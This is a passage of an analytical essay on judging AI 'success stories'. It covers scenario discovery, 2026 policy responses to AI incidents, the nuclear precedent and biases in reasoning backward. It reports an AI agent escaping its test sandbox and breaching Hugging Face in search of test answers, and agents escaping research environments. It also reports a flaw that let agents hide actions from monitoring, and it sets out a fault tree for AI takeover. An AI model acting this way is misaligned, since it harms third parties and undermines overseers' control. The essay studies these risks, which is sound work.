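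The 9% isn't the law's probability of success, because the 125 combinations aren't equally likely. Someone who thought shares below 60% were unrealistic would run only 27 of them, and 41% of those would succeed. Scenario discovery has the same limitation here as a count of stories, but it identifies the conditions under which a policy works before anyone has to agree on probabilities. People can then concentrate on how likely those conditions are.

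With a larger model, an algorithm can also find patterns that are only accidents of the sample. The guide describes two checks for this. Researchers can repeat the search on different samples of the runs to see whether similar boxes appear, and they can estimate the probability that the algorithm restricted an assumption by chance. Neither check can detect errors in the model itself.

The people who use the results also have to understand them. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, using behavioural experiments and structured interviews with decision-makers.

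### What it would take for AI

To use scenario discovery on the transition to TAI, researchers would need a model of how policies affect the risk of catastrophe. A water planner can start from rainfall records and reservoir sizes. Nobody has comparable data on how companies behave when their AI systems can do most of their research, or on how often safety tests miss a system that is hiding its aims.

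The model would also have to include people's reactions. In the audit example, the three shares vary independently, but they might not in reality. As auditors got better at recognising dangerous systems, companies might show them fewer. Raising the second share from 60% to 100% would then lower the first, and the law could stop no more systems than before. Researchers would probably have to run several models with different assumptions about such reactions, because changing the numbers in one model can't add a relationship it leaves out.

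They would also have to agree on what counts as success. If survival were enough, a policy that leads to a permanent dictatorship could count as successful in thousands of runs.

Nobody seems to have published a full scenario discovery study of the transition, but Convergence Analysis reviews several projects that include parts of one. Hua and Belfield asked how well EU competition law would work under different AI developments. Their five variables give 486 combinations, far too many to think through individually, so they mostly considered one variable at a time. This hides interactions like the one between auditors and companies.

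Kilian and colleagues reduced their millions of combinations to four scenarios by surveying experts and clustering their forecasts by computer. This resembles scenario discovery, but the clusters group futures that the experts think belong together. Scenario discovery looks for futures in which a given policy fails, which might include combinations that few experts expect.

The closest work is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* by Clarke and colleagues, which maps 26 variables that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another. Researchers could represent a strategy as a change to one variable and, in principle, trace its effect on the risk. Convergence Analysis considers the approach fragile, since it takes a lot of work to get right and a diagram of causes and effects may not capture something so complex and unprecedented. Safety engineers have moved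 away from such diagrams for similar reasons.

A smaller study might be more realistic. Researchers could apply a simple model of how risk accumulates, like the one in *Agreements Have a Clock*, to one policy, such as an inspection agreement. They could vary how many chips a country hides, how fast safety research progresses and how long the agreement lasts. The results would depend heavily on the model, but they could show, for example, how long an agreement must last before hidden chips matter more than slow research.

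## Checking the stories' causal claims against events

Nobody can yet check whether a success story would end well, but many stories describe early on how governments and companies react to danger, and some of those reactions have now begun. In the 2022 accident story, for instance, a finance firm's AI crashes the stock market and governments respond with strict rules. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, so we can compare how governments responded with the response in the story.

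### What one case can show

A single case can refute a claim that something always or never happens. But most steps in success stories are claims about what tends to happen, and one case can only make these more or less believable. The size of this change depends on what we would have expected to see if the claim were false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that serious AI accidents usually bring binding national rules within six months. The reader expects rules after 80% of accidents if the claim is true, and after 20% if it is false. One accident without new rules should then lower the reader's confidence from 50% to 20%. But if the accident did little harm, the reader might have expected rules only 40% of the time if the claim were true, and 10% if it were false. The lack of rules would then lower the reader's confidence only to 40%.

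A response that follows an accident might have come anyway. Dates help to check this, because a bill drafted in June can't be the result of a breach in July, although the breach may win it more votes. The reasons politicians give are weaker evidence, because politicians often present an old idea as the answer to the latest news. Even a rule that an accident clearly caused might still do nothing to reduce the risk.

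### The breach of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports investigators' findings that an agent escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant for the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The investigators believe it had inferred that the platform might hold the test answers. They recovered about 17,600 actions it took between 9 and 13 July.

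It accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to such tests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs in the 2022 story, and the breach did far less harm than that, so it is only a weak test of the story.

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, and Google disclosed incidents too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

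One reader of the 2022 stories thought that regulation didn't require an accident, because governments would pay more attention to AI anyway as it became visibly more powerful. The reader also predicted that an accident wouldn't be enough to produce good regulation. Governments would probably be angry with whoever was responsible and fix the particular weakness that the accident had revealed. Even strict rules would probably cover only the deployment of AI in the field where the accident happened, not its development, so companies could go on building more powerful models.

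### Which responses the breach caused

The clearest result of the breach is a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, which fits the prediction that governments would direct their anger at whoever was responsible. The state accuses the company of public nuisance and unfair competition under existing law. It wants a court order against further violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI organisations. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very small for OpenAI, and the court order could matter much more. No court has tested the allegations yet, and OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

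The breach also seems to have prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a response to the incident. Two members of the House introduced it on 23 July, only two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). This was so soon that they may already have had some of it written.

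Several other responses began earlier or had other causes. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on overseeing the most advanced AI, grew out of a draft from June. One of its sponsors and the main sponsor of the Kill Switch Act had introduced a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals in April. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the leading AI companies became public in September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report in which sources said three senators were working on a bipartisan safety bill more because of an Anthropic researcher's resignation than because of any accident.

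The White House accord of 29 September is harder to classify. Six technology executives agreed to cooperate with outside auditors, and promised that their products would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). They probably would not have chosen those words without the summer's incidents. But the accord is voluntary, so the incidents seem to have affected what the companies promised without leading the president to demand a law.

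AI also became a major issue in the November midterm elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, which many people dislike for their use of energy and water. Such measures might slow AI development slightly, but they wouldn't stop an agent from escaping its sandbox.

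The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If President Trump vetoed an AI law, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone voted, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

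The federal government did tighten its controls on AI chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule came during a scandal about an affair between the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal also increased support in Congress for stricter export controls, so it may have done more than the escaped agents to bring about binding federal rules on AI in 2026.

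The breach led to a lawsuit and probably a bill, and it made some existing proposals more urgent, but it hadn't produced a restrictive national law by the end of November. The lack of such a law is only modest evidence against the accident story, because the breach did so little damage.

People may also disagree about whether AI caused an accident. In mid-November, email, flights, banking and other services in the United States failed within a few days of one another. The Director of National Intelligence said there had been no cyberattack, and that many institutions were patching old systems. Senator Mark Warner thought AI played a role, because it finds weaknesses so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch huge numbers of systems at once. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) also quotes a Stanford researcher who thought a common cause unlikely but said nobody could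 rule one out. Warner and the Director could both be right if AI caused the outages indirectly. In the 2022 story, by contrast, everybody knows which system caused the crash, and advocates can say exactly what they want to regulate.

### Whether the rules would reach development

The Kill Switch Act shows that the 2022 reader's worry about deployment was justified. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that a company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days, but incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count.

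The July breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the Act seems not to cover the kind of incident that prompted it. The earlier audit example had almost the same gap, where a law about systems on sale didn't cover a dangerous system that the company used only internally. The sponsors may have wanted to let companies test dangerous abilities without reporting every success, which is reasonable, but they could have done this and still required a report whenever a test reaches somebody else's computers.

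The prediction was less accurate for the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was revising it in November. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, where AI does much of the work of developing its own successors. These requirements would apply to AI development and wouldn't be confined to cybersecurity. But Trahan hadn't published a new text by 26 November, and her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

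### Whether companies hold back voluntarily

In many success stories, a leading company slows down because its systems have become too dangerous. This looked less likely in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. But both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training later that year, so a company can evidently pause training without having pledged to.

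OpenAI stopped twice. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two separate developments as background, the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might cross the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking abilities. Either might have been enough on its own, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused without the breach.

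The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and mistakes in OpenAI's own setup, and some of these let agents escape and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

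This is evidence that a company will stop valuable work when it sees a danger. But the September pause lasted 11 days, and in Karnofsky's stories a careful developer might have to test its systems for months while a reckless competitor catches up. OpenAI also had a visible fault to repair and could decide for itself when it had finished. It might find it much harder to pause over a system that behaves perfectly in every test but might be hiding its aims. Nobody can fix that problem in a week, and the company's staff might disagree about whether it exists.

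OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord. He and his wife had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the couple donated as private individuals, and the company has called for federal safety rules. But if the people who run AI companies help defeat candidates who favour regulation, their own restraint might make a binding limit less likely, because they could cite it as proof that none is needed.

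### Whether audits become law, and what they find

At least one state, Illinois, has already written independent audits into law through SB 315, but a federal law could undo this. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Trahan's later outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. A success story in which Congress passes an audit law should cover what happens to state laws, because a weak federal law could replace a stronger state law.

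Events in 2026 also provide some evidence on whether audits would work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported finding several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs. Outside reviewers can therefore find serious problems that a company has missed. The review doesn't show how many problems the reviewers failed to find, or what OpenAI would have done if the repairs had delayed it by six months.

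In the earlier audit example, the law failed mainly because companies showed the auditors only half of their dangerous systems. California's complaint describes a roughly comparable real case. It says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but admitted to state investigators that there had been more than 80. If so, the public knew about no more than a third of them. These figures count incidents rather than systems, and not every incident was a successful attack.

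California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general. If an attorney general with subpoenas has trouble getting this information, an audit law that doesn't specify what auditors may see could achieve very little.

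### Whether the United States and China recognise a shared interest

In the 2022 story about cooperation, the great powers agree to prevent hasty development of TAI, even though this requires significant sacrifices from them. On 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

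The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying they wanted to prevent misunderstandings but should have no illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

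Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not launch any major military operation without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the talks produced no major breakthrough. That week China was also threatening to retaliate against the new American chip controls.

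Both leaders may have mainly wanted good relations while they negotiated over tariffs, and talks about AI may have been easy to agree on. The agreements so far don't test this explanation, because neither country has to build less AI or let the other inspect anything. The first test would be a proposal that requires them to give something up. Bessent did say that the military agreement would survive the two countries' competition, but he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

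Plan A depends on a much more demanding deal, which the United States proposes. The Shenzhen meeting fits Kokotajlo's guess that the United States would be harder to persuade than China. But it's easy for a country that is behind to call for coordination, so Xi's words don't show that China would accept inspections.

An incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. That would reduce the risk of war without making the agent safer.

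### The nuclear precedent

After 1945, some of the world's most famous scientists and philosophers wrote similar success stories about how humanity could escape nuclear war. We can compare those stories with what happened next. Convergence Analysis discusses three of their proposals.

The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to coordinate early enough to avoid an arms race. He interested President Roosevelt in the idea, but had a disastrous meeting with Winston Churchill. Roosevelt deferred to Churchill, so the plan, which depended on three governments, failed before one of them had seriously considered it.

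Albert Einstein thought world government was the only acceptable answer. He wanted willing countries to form a federation first and leave the offer open to the Soviet bloc, which might change its mind during a period of armed peace. Even Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, once argued for world government. But the plan required the two strongest countries to give up much of their independence to an institution that didn't exist yet, and neither had a strong enough reason to go first.

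The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed something harsher. He thought that while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it could make other countries disarm or join a close alliance under its leadership. If this took one or two wars, he expected them to be short. The monopoly ended in 1949, and Einstein explained why a preventive war was a terrible idea even before then. No military leader thought that the Soviet Union would surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, and the victors would then have had to rebuild a ruined Western Europe.

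The risk fell, as far as it did, through less ambitious means. Each side could destroy the other, so neither attacked. Nuclear bombs remained hard to make, so only a few states had them, and satellites and inspectors could often detect when another state was trying to build them.

Some of the formal measures followed a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The following year the two superpowers set up a direct communications link and, together with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, though neither measure reduced the number of bombs. This history only partly supports the claim that accidents bring regulation. Negotiations for a test ban had begun in 1958, so the crisis probably sped up an existing effort, much as the Hugging Face breach seems to have done for some bills.

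Einstein wrote that the alternatives to his plan for a world government would inevitably lead to a war that destroyed civilisation. More than 70 years later, there is no world government and that war hasn't happened. He saw the danger clearly, but he was wrong, at least so far, that only a world government could prevent the war. People who now say that only a moratorium, or only Plan A, can prevent a catastrophe could be making the same mistake.

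However, we can't conclude that the world was ever safe without a world government. There might have been a 40% chance of nuclear war that we were lucky to avoid, and we can't tell from a single history. An accident or a false alarm could still start a nuclear war.

The nuclear precedent is least useful where the technologies differ. AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might escape from the people who build it, so deterrence could fail even if every government behaved sensibly. Countries can also copy or steal a trained AI system far more easily than a bomb, and might use it long before they could have built their own. Both differences make the nuclear outcome harder to repeat. Another difference could help, because a government that expects to lose control of superintelligence has a selfish reason not to build it, even if its rivals do nothing in return, and no government had such a reason to avoid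 nuclear weapons.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published before Plan A, can now be partly checked against events. The group graded the scenario and found that progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, though it later said the figure was "more like 75%". An event that the scenario places 30 months after publication would happen after about 46 months at 65% of the pace, or after 40 months at 75%. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but in *AI 2027* progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research.

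That is a good result for such a specific forecast, though the group graded its own work. *AI 2027* also predicted, controversially, that the length of coding tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that this seemed to be coming true, but it was hard to tell because METR's benchmark for measuring it had become too easy for the best systems. His median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research was the end of 2028.

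This makes Plan A's starting conditions more believable. If the group is roughly right about the pace, governments have a few years to act rather than several decades. A reader might also trust the group more in general, since it has thought carefully about AI and made predictions that could have turned out embarrassingly wrong.

But accurate forecasts in *AI 2027* would give almost no support to claims about which policies would work. A doctor may accurately predict how fast a disease will progress in untreated patients without knowing which drug would cure it. Similarly, *AI 2027* mostly describes what happens if AI progress continues unchecked, while Plan A claims that the world would be safer if governments inspected chips and companies published their research. Nobody has tried either policy on the scale that Plan A requires.

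The arithmetic from the start of this section leads to the same conclusion. Suppose one researcher thinks Plan A would greatly reduce the risk, and another thinks it would increase it by encouraging countries to build huge data centres. Both expected AI to progress at about 70% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The grading fits both views equally well, so it shouldn't change the probability of either.

Plan A also begins with a series of alarming incidents in the late 2020s. It came out on 9 July 2026, the same day as the earliest of the agent's recovered actions, so the breach can't have influenced it. An incident of this kind therefore came quickly, although it was much less serious than some that people fear. In the scenario, such incidents lead the president to propose a deal to China, but in November 2026 the real president was still rejecting any global rules that might restrain AI.

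This doesn't refute Plan A, which stipulates the American decision as advice, but it does suggest that the danger is easier to predict than how leaders will respond to it.

Researchers can learn which policies work only if someone tries them, preferably in some places and not others. Illinois might provide a small example. If auditors there find faults that companies had missed, and the companies repair them before release, that would support one part of the audit story. Researchers would still have to check whether the same companies were making those repairs elsewhere without an audit.

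## Errors in reasoning backward from a desired future

Until governments have tried more of these policies, authors must rely mainly on their own judgement about what would work. Starting from a good ending can distort that judgement, and psychologists have measured some of the distortions. Other errors come from the structure of a success story, which describes one route and only the dangers along it.

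### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. People often judge otherwise when one event looks like a cause of the other, and experience with forecasting doesn't prevent this. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

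No forecaster saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. Reading about the invasion may also have reminded the second group of a danger the first group had overlooked. If so, the mistake was to rate the suspension alone too low. Another result in the same study fits this explanation. Forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and gave the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. This gap was smaller than the one for the invasion, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest the reason is that a fall in consumption makes people think of prices anyway.

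A success story can correct some readers who thought survival was impossible because they couldn't imagine how it would happen. An ending is at least as likely as any story that leads to it, so anyone who gives Plan A a 5% chance of happening and working should give success at least a 5% chance. But a reader who thinks the detailed story is more likely than its ending alone has made an error.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible conclusions by probability. One group ranked "killed one of his employees" as less probable, on average, than another group ranked the same statement with the addition that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. He might have killed the employee for some other reason, so the version with the motive can't be more probable. Success stories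 ought to explain why each government acts as it does, because the explanation gives readers something to check, but it also makes the story more persuasive than it should be.

The effect is worse in a long story. The earlier ten-step story, with an 80% chance at each step, had about an 11% chance of coming true, and raising each step to 90% only brings this to 35% (0.9¹⁰). A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing wrong, since each is very likely. The 65% chance of failure is spread over all ten steps, from 10% at the first to about 4% at the last. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios biases people towards expecting a plan made of likely steps to succeed, even though it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

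*Burdensome Details* applies these findings to people who write elaborate histories of the future. The essay expresses doubt that noticing the error in a direct comparison does much to help people avoid it elsewhere. Readers of a success story rarely get to make that comparison, because they aren't shown the ending on its own alongside the full story.

It may help to ask how many out of 1,000 imagined worlds would have a treaty, and how many of those would also have working inspections. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make far fewer errors of this kind when they think about numbers of cases. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used such results to argue that researchers had exaggerated these biases. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that people's judgements of frequency also show large and systematic biases. Counting imaginary worlds probably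 makes an author's arithmetic more consistent, but the numbers are still guesses.

### When multiplying the steps is too pessimistic

The 35% is the chance that events follow the story exactly. People usually care about the ending, and they can often replace a step that fails. If a treaty collapses, for instance, the countries with the most chips might keep a less formal agreement. Suppose people could find a substitute for half of the steps that fail. Each step would then succeed or be replaced 95% of the time, and the chance of reaching the ending would rise from 35% to 60%.

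People who multiply long chains of probabilities also tend to set the later ones too low. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation was clearly flawed, because surviving the first three stages would have shown that Trump was much stronger than he had seemed. His chance at the fourth should therefore have been well above 50%.

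The same thing can happen with governments. Suppose half of possible worlds have competent, cooperative governments that complete any given step 95% of the time, and the other half have governments that complete it 45% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give the first step a 70% chance. Using 70% for every step gives a less than 3% chance of completing all ten. The true chance is about 30%, because nearly every world that gets through the early steps has a competent government, which will usually complete the later ones too.

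This argument works only for steps that depend on the same thing. If two governments negotiate a treaty well, they will probably also run the inspections well. But their diplomatic success is very weak evidence of whether anyone can invent a reliable test for hidden aims in an AI system, so an author shouldn't use it to raise the probability of that step.

### Imagining an outcome makes people expect it

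*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 US presidential election, in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's results over the season were no different. Asking some students to also explain the event they had imagined made no further difference to their predictions.

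Other psychologists have found the same kind of effect with psychiatric case histories, social theories and people's expectations of their own performance. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports an experiment that also shows how to remove it. The analysis covered 307 students, who read about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers to four questions about taking risks, so the information showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others explained why they might make worse ones, and a third group explained both. A control group did arithmetic. Everyone then rated the real relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship, and estimated the correlation.

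| What students explained | Average rating | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 | 0.32 |
| Risk-takers do worse | 5.9 | −0.17 |
| Risk-takers do better | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| Worse, then better | 8.9 | 0.33 |
| Better, then worse | 8.7 | 0.33 |

Finding a good explanation isn't always a good reason to become more confident. These students all had the same information, and explaining it moved them in opposite directions, so the change can't have been an improvement for both groups. They were also about equally confident in their answers whichever explanation they had written, so an author who has persuaded themselves in this way probably won't notice.

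*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, proposes that people explain a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it could account for the evidence. While they do this, they look for different information, interpret it differently and neglect the alternatives. According to the review, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Backcasting is such a task because it starts by assuming the good ending.

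Hirt and Markman's remedy was to have people explain a second outcome, which didn't have to be the opposite of the first but did have to seem plausible. Students who explained why risk-taking might help, and then why it might make no difference, gave about the same ratings as the control group. An author could therefore follow a story in which an inspection treaty works with one in which governments sign it and it makes little difference. Adding an implausible story, such as one in which everyone ignores the treaty and dies the next day, probably wouldn't help.

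These experiments don't show that researchers who write success stories are badly biased. The subjects were students thinking briefly about topics they knew little about. Someone who has studied AI policy for years may be less easily swayed. The same mechanism would affect readers of failure stories, which are more common. A reader who has spent years imagining catastrophes might come closer to the truth by working through a few successes.

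### More reasons, but not necessarily better ones

Authors often write as if the good ending had already happened, for example by having a historian in 2060 explain how humanity survived. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington tested a similar framing in 1989. According to Collins's *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur.

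The researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were. Collins points out that the psychologist Gary Klein later described the finding as people getting better at identifying reasons correctly, which is a much stronger claim. Klein made that claim while recommending the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and tries to explain why. Collins calls the academic literature on the premortem thin.

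The result suggests that someone writing a success story will list more factors if they treat success as certain. A longer list is useful at the start, when the main danger is missing something important. If a writer thinks of ten factors by asking how success might happen and thirteen by asking how it did happen, the extra three could include the best one on the list, or they could all be wrong.

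### A factor on one path may be dispensable

A factor can be necessary in an author's success story and still raise the chance of success less than it seems to, because there may be other routes that don't require it.

Suppose there are three independent ways to avoid a catastrophe. Alignment might be easy (40%), a treaty might hold back dangerous systems (30%), or defenders might stop the dangerous systems that people release (20%). The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 66%. Without the treaty, it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%. The treaty therefore adds about 14 percentage points rather than 30, because in more than half of the worlds where it works, at least one other route would have been enough.

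A dispensable route can still be valuable, because nobody knows in advance which routes will be open, and 14 points is a very large benefit. The result would change if the routes interfered with each other, as a race and a treaty would, or if they shared a factor, such as secure model weights.

### A necessary step may be out of reach

An author who reasons backward can always add an earlier step. For example, the author might explain that the world is safe because inspectors find every hidden project, that they can do so because all governments give them full access, and that governments allow this because they have come to trust one another. Each step makes sense, but nobody knows how to bring about that trust. The explanation is complete only when it reaches back to an action that somebody could take now.

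A step can also become possible too late to help. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, consider enhancing human abilities, perhaps by connecting brains to computers, so that people can keep up with AI as it improves. They note that this may require technology that doesn't exist until after the dangerous AI does. Someone who reasons backward from a world where humans kept up might make enhancement a top priority, even though it might not be available in time.

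One way to check a story built backward from success is to also work forward from the present. The author lists what must be true shortly before success and, separately, what specific people could achieve in the next year or two, then asks whether those achievements could lead to the conditions for success. If success needs working inspections within five years, and the most officials could do this year is fund a trial at one data centre, the author can try to work out what would have to happen in each of the remaining four years.

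This test can be too strict, because an action that is politically impossible today may become possible after a frightening accident. Preparing for that action now can still be worthwhile, for instance by drafting the treaty or designing the equipment.

### A single stipulation can do all the work

Sometimes a story explains every step carefully except the hardest one. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed other researchers' alignment proposals in his 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and argued that most of them didn't address what he thought was the central difficulty.

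Soares expects that at some point an AI system will become able to master subjects far from anything in its training. Its abilities would carry over because the same good reasoning works in every subject, and contact with the world corrects bad reasoning. Nothing similar would correct its goals. A system might have behaved well throughout training because wanting to help and wanting something else led to the same behaviour there, and the difference would appear only once it was powerful. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had surviving offspring, and their intelligence also worked for physics and engineering, but people used it to invent contraception. A plan could therefore succeed completely at making today's systems behave better and still fail at this transition.

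Many success stories don't show whether their alignment research would succeed. Plan A's claims about inspectors, for example, could all be true even if the alignment research failed.

Improving the other steps in a success story can do little to make up for a weak one. Suppose the political steps together have a 90% chance of success and alignment research then has a 30% chance, for a total of 27%. Making the political steps certain would raise the total only to 30%, while raising the research's chance to 40% would bring it to 36%. An author who writes mostly about the political steps may therefore be improving the wrong part of the story.

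However, many researchers reject Soares's premise. Karnofsky, for example, thinks the first human-level systems might be easy to align, and people could then use them to help align their successors. If abilities improve gradually, researchers may see goals going wrong while systems are still weak enough to correct. An author may also have good reasons to assume the research succeeds. For example, a story about inspections can support the claim that if alignment takes less than ten years, a treaty of a certain kind would allow enough time. That claim is useful even if nobody can say how long alignment will take, as long as the author presents it as conditional.

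### Threats that never arise

An author who reasons backward from a success finds only the dangers that somebody in the story overcame. If careful tests catch a misaligned system and nobody tries to steal it, the author learns that testing matters, but securing the data centre against theft seems unnecessary.

Safety engineers have long used a method that starts from the failure. In a fault tree, the analyst puts the disaster at the top and asks which events could combine to cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. The analyst then asks the same question about each of those events. Barrett and Baum built a tree like this for a catastrophe in which a superintelligent AI seizes control from humanity. Near the top are six conditions, all of which must hold:

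1. An AI can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
2. Somebody builds an AI able to start this process.
3. Containment fails, and the resulting AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of these would prevent this kind of catastrophe, so the tree looks reassuring at this level, but it looks less so further down. The attempt to give an AI safe goals could fail because nobody tried, the theory was wrong, programmers made a mistake, an adversary interfered, or for some other reason. Barrett and Baum consider three types of attempt, each of which could fail in these five ways, either before or during the AI's rapid improvement, making 30 entries. They also show which events each measure might prevent. For example, boards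 that review risky research could stop somebody from building the AI or insist on containment.

The fault tree includes no probabilities, and in some places it was unclear whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. One part of the tree covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself. Any one of them might be enough, or all four might have to work. If each has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of failure is 0.2⁴ = 0.16% in the first case and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% in the second. Research that settled which case holds could be more useful than a much better estimate of the 80%.

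### A worked example with three events

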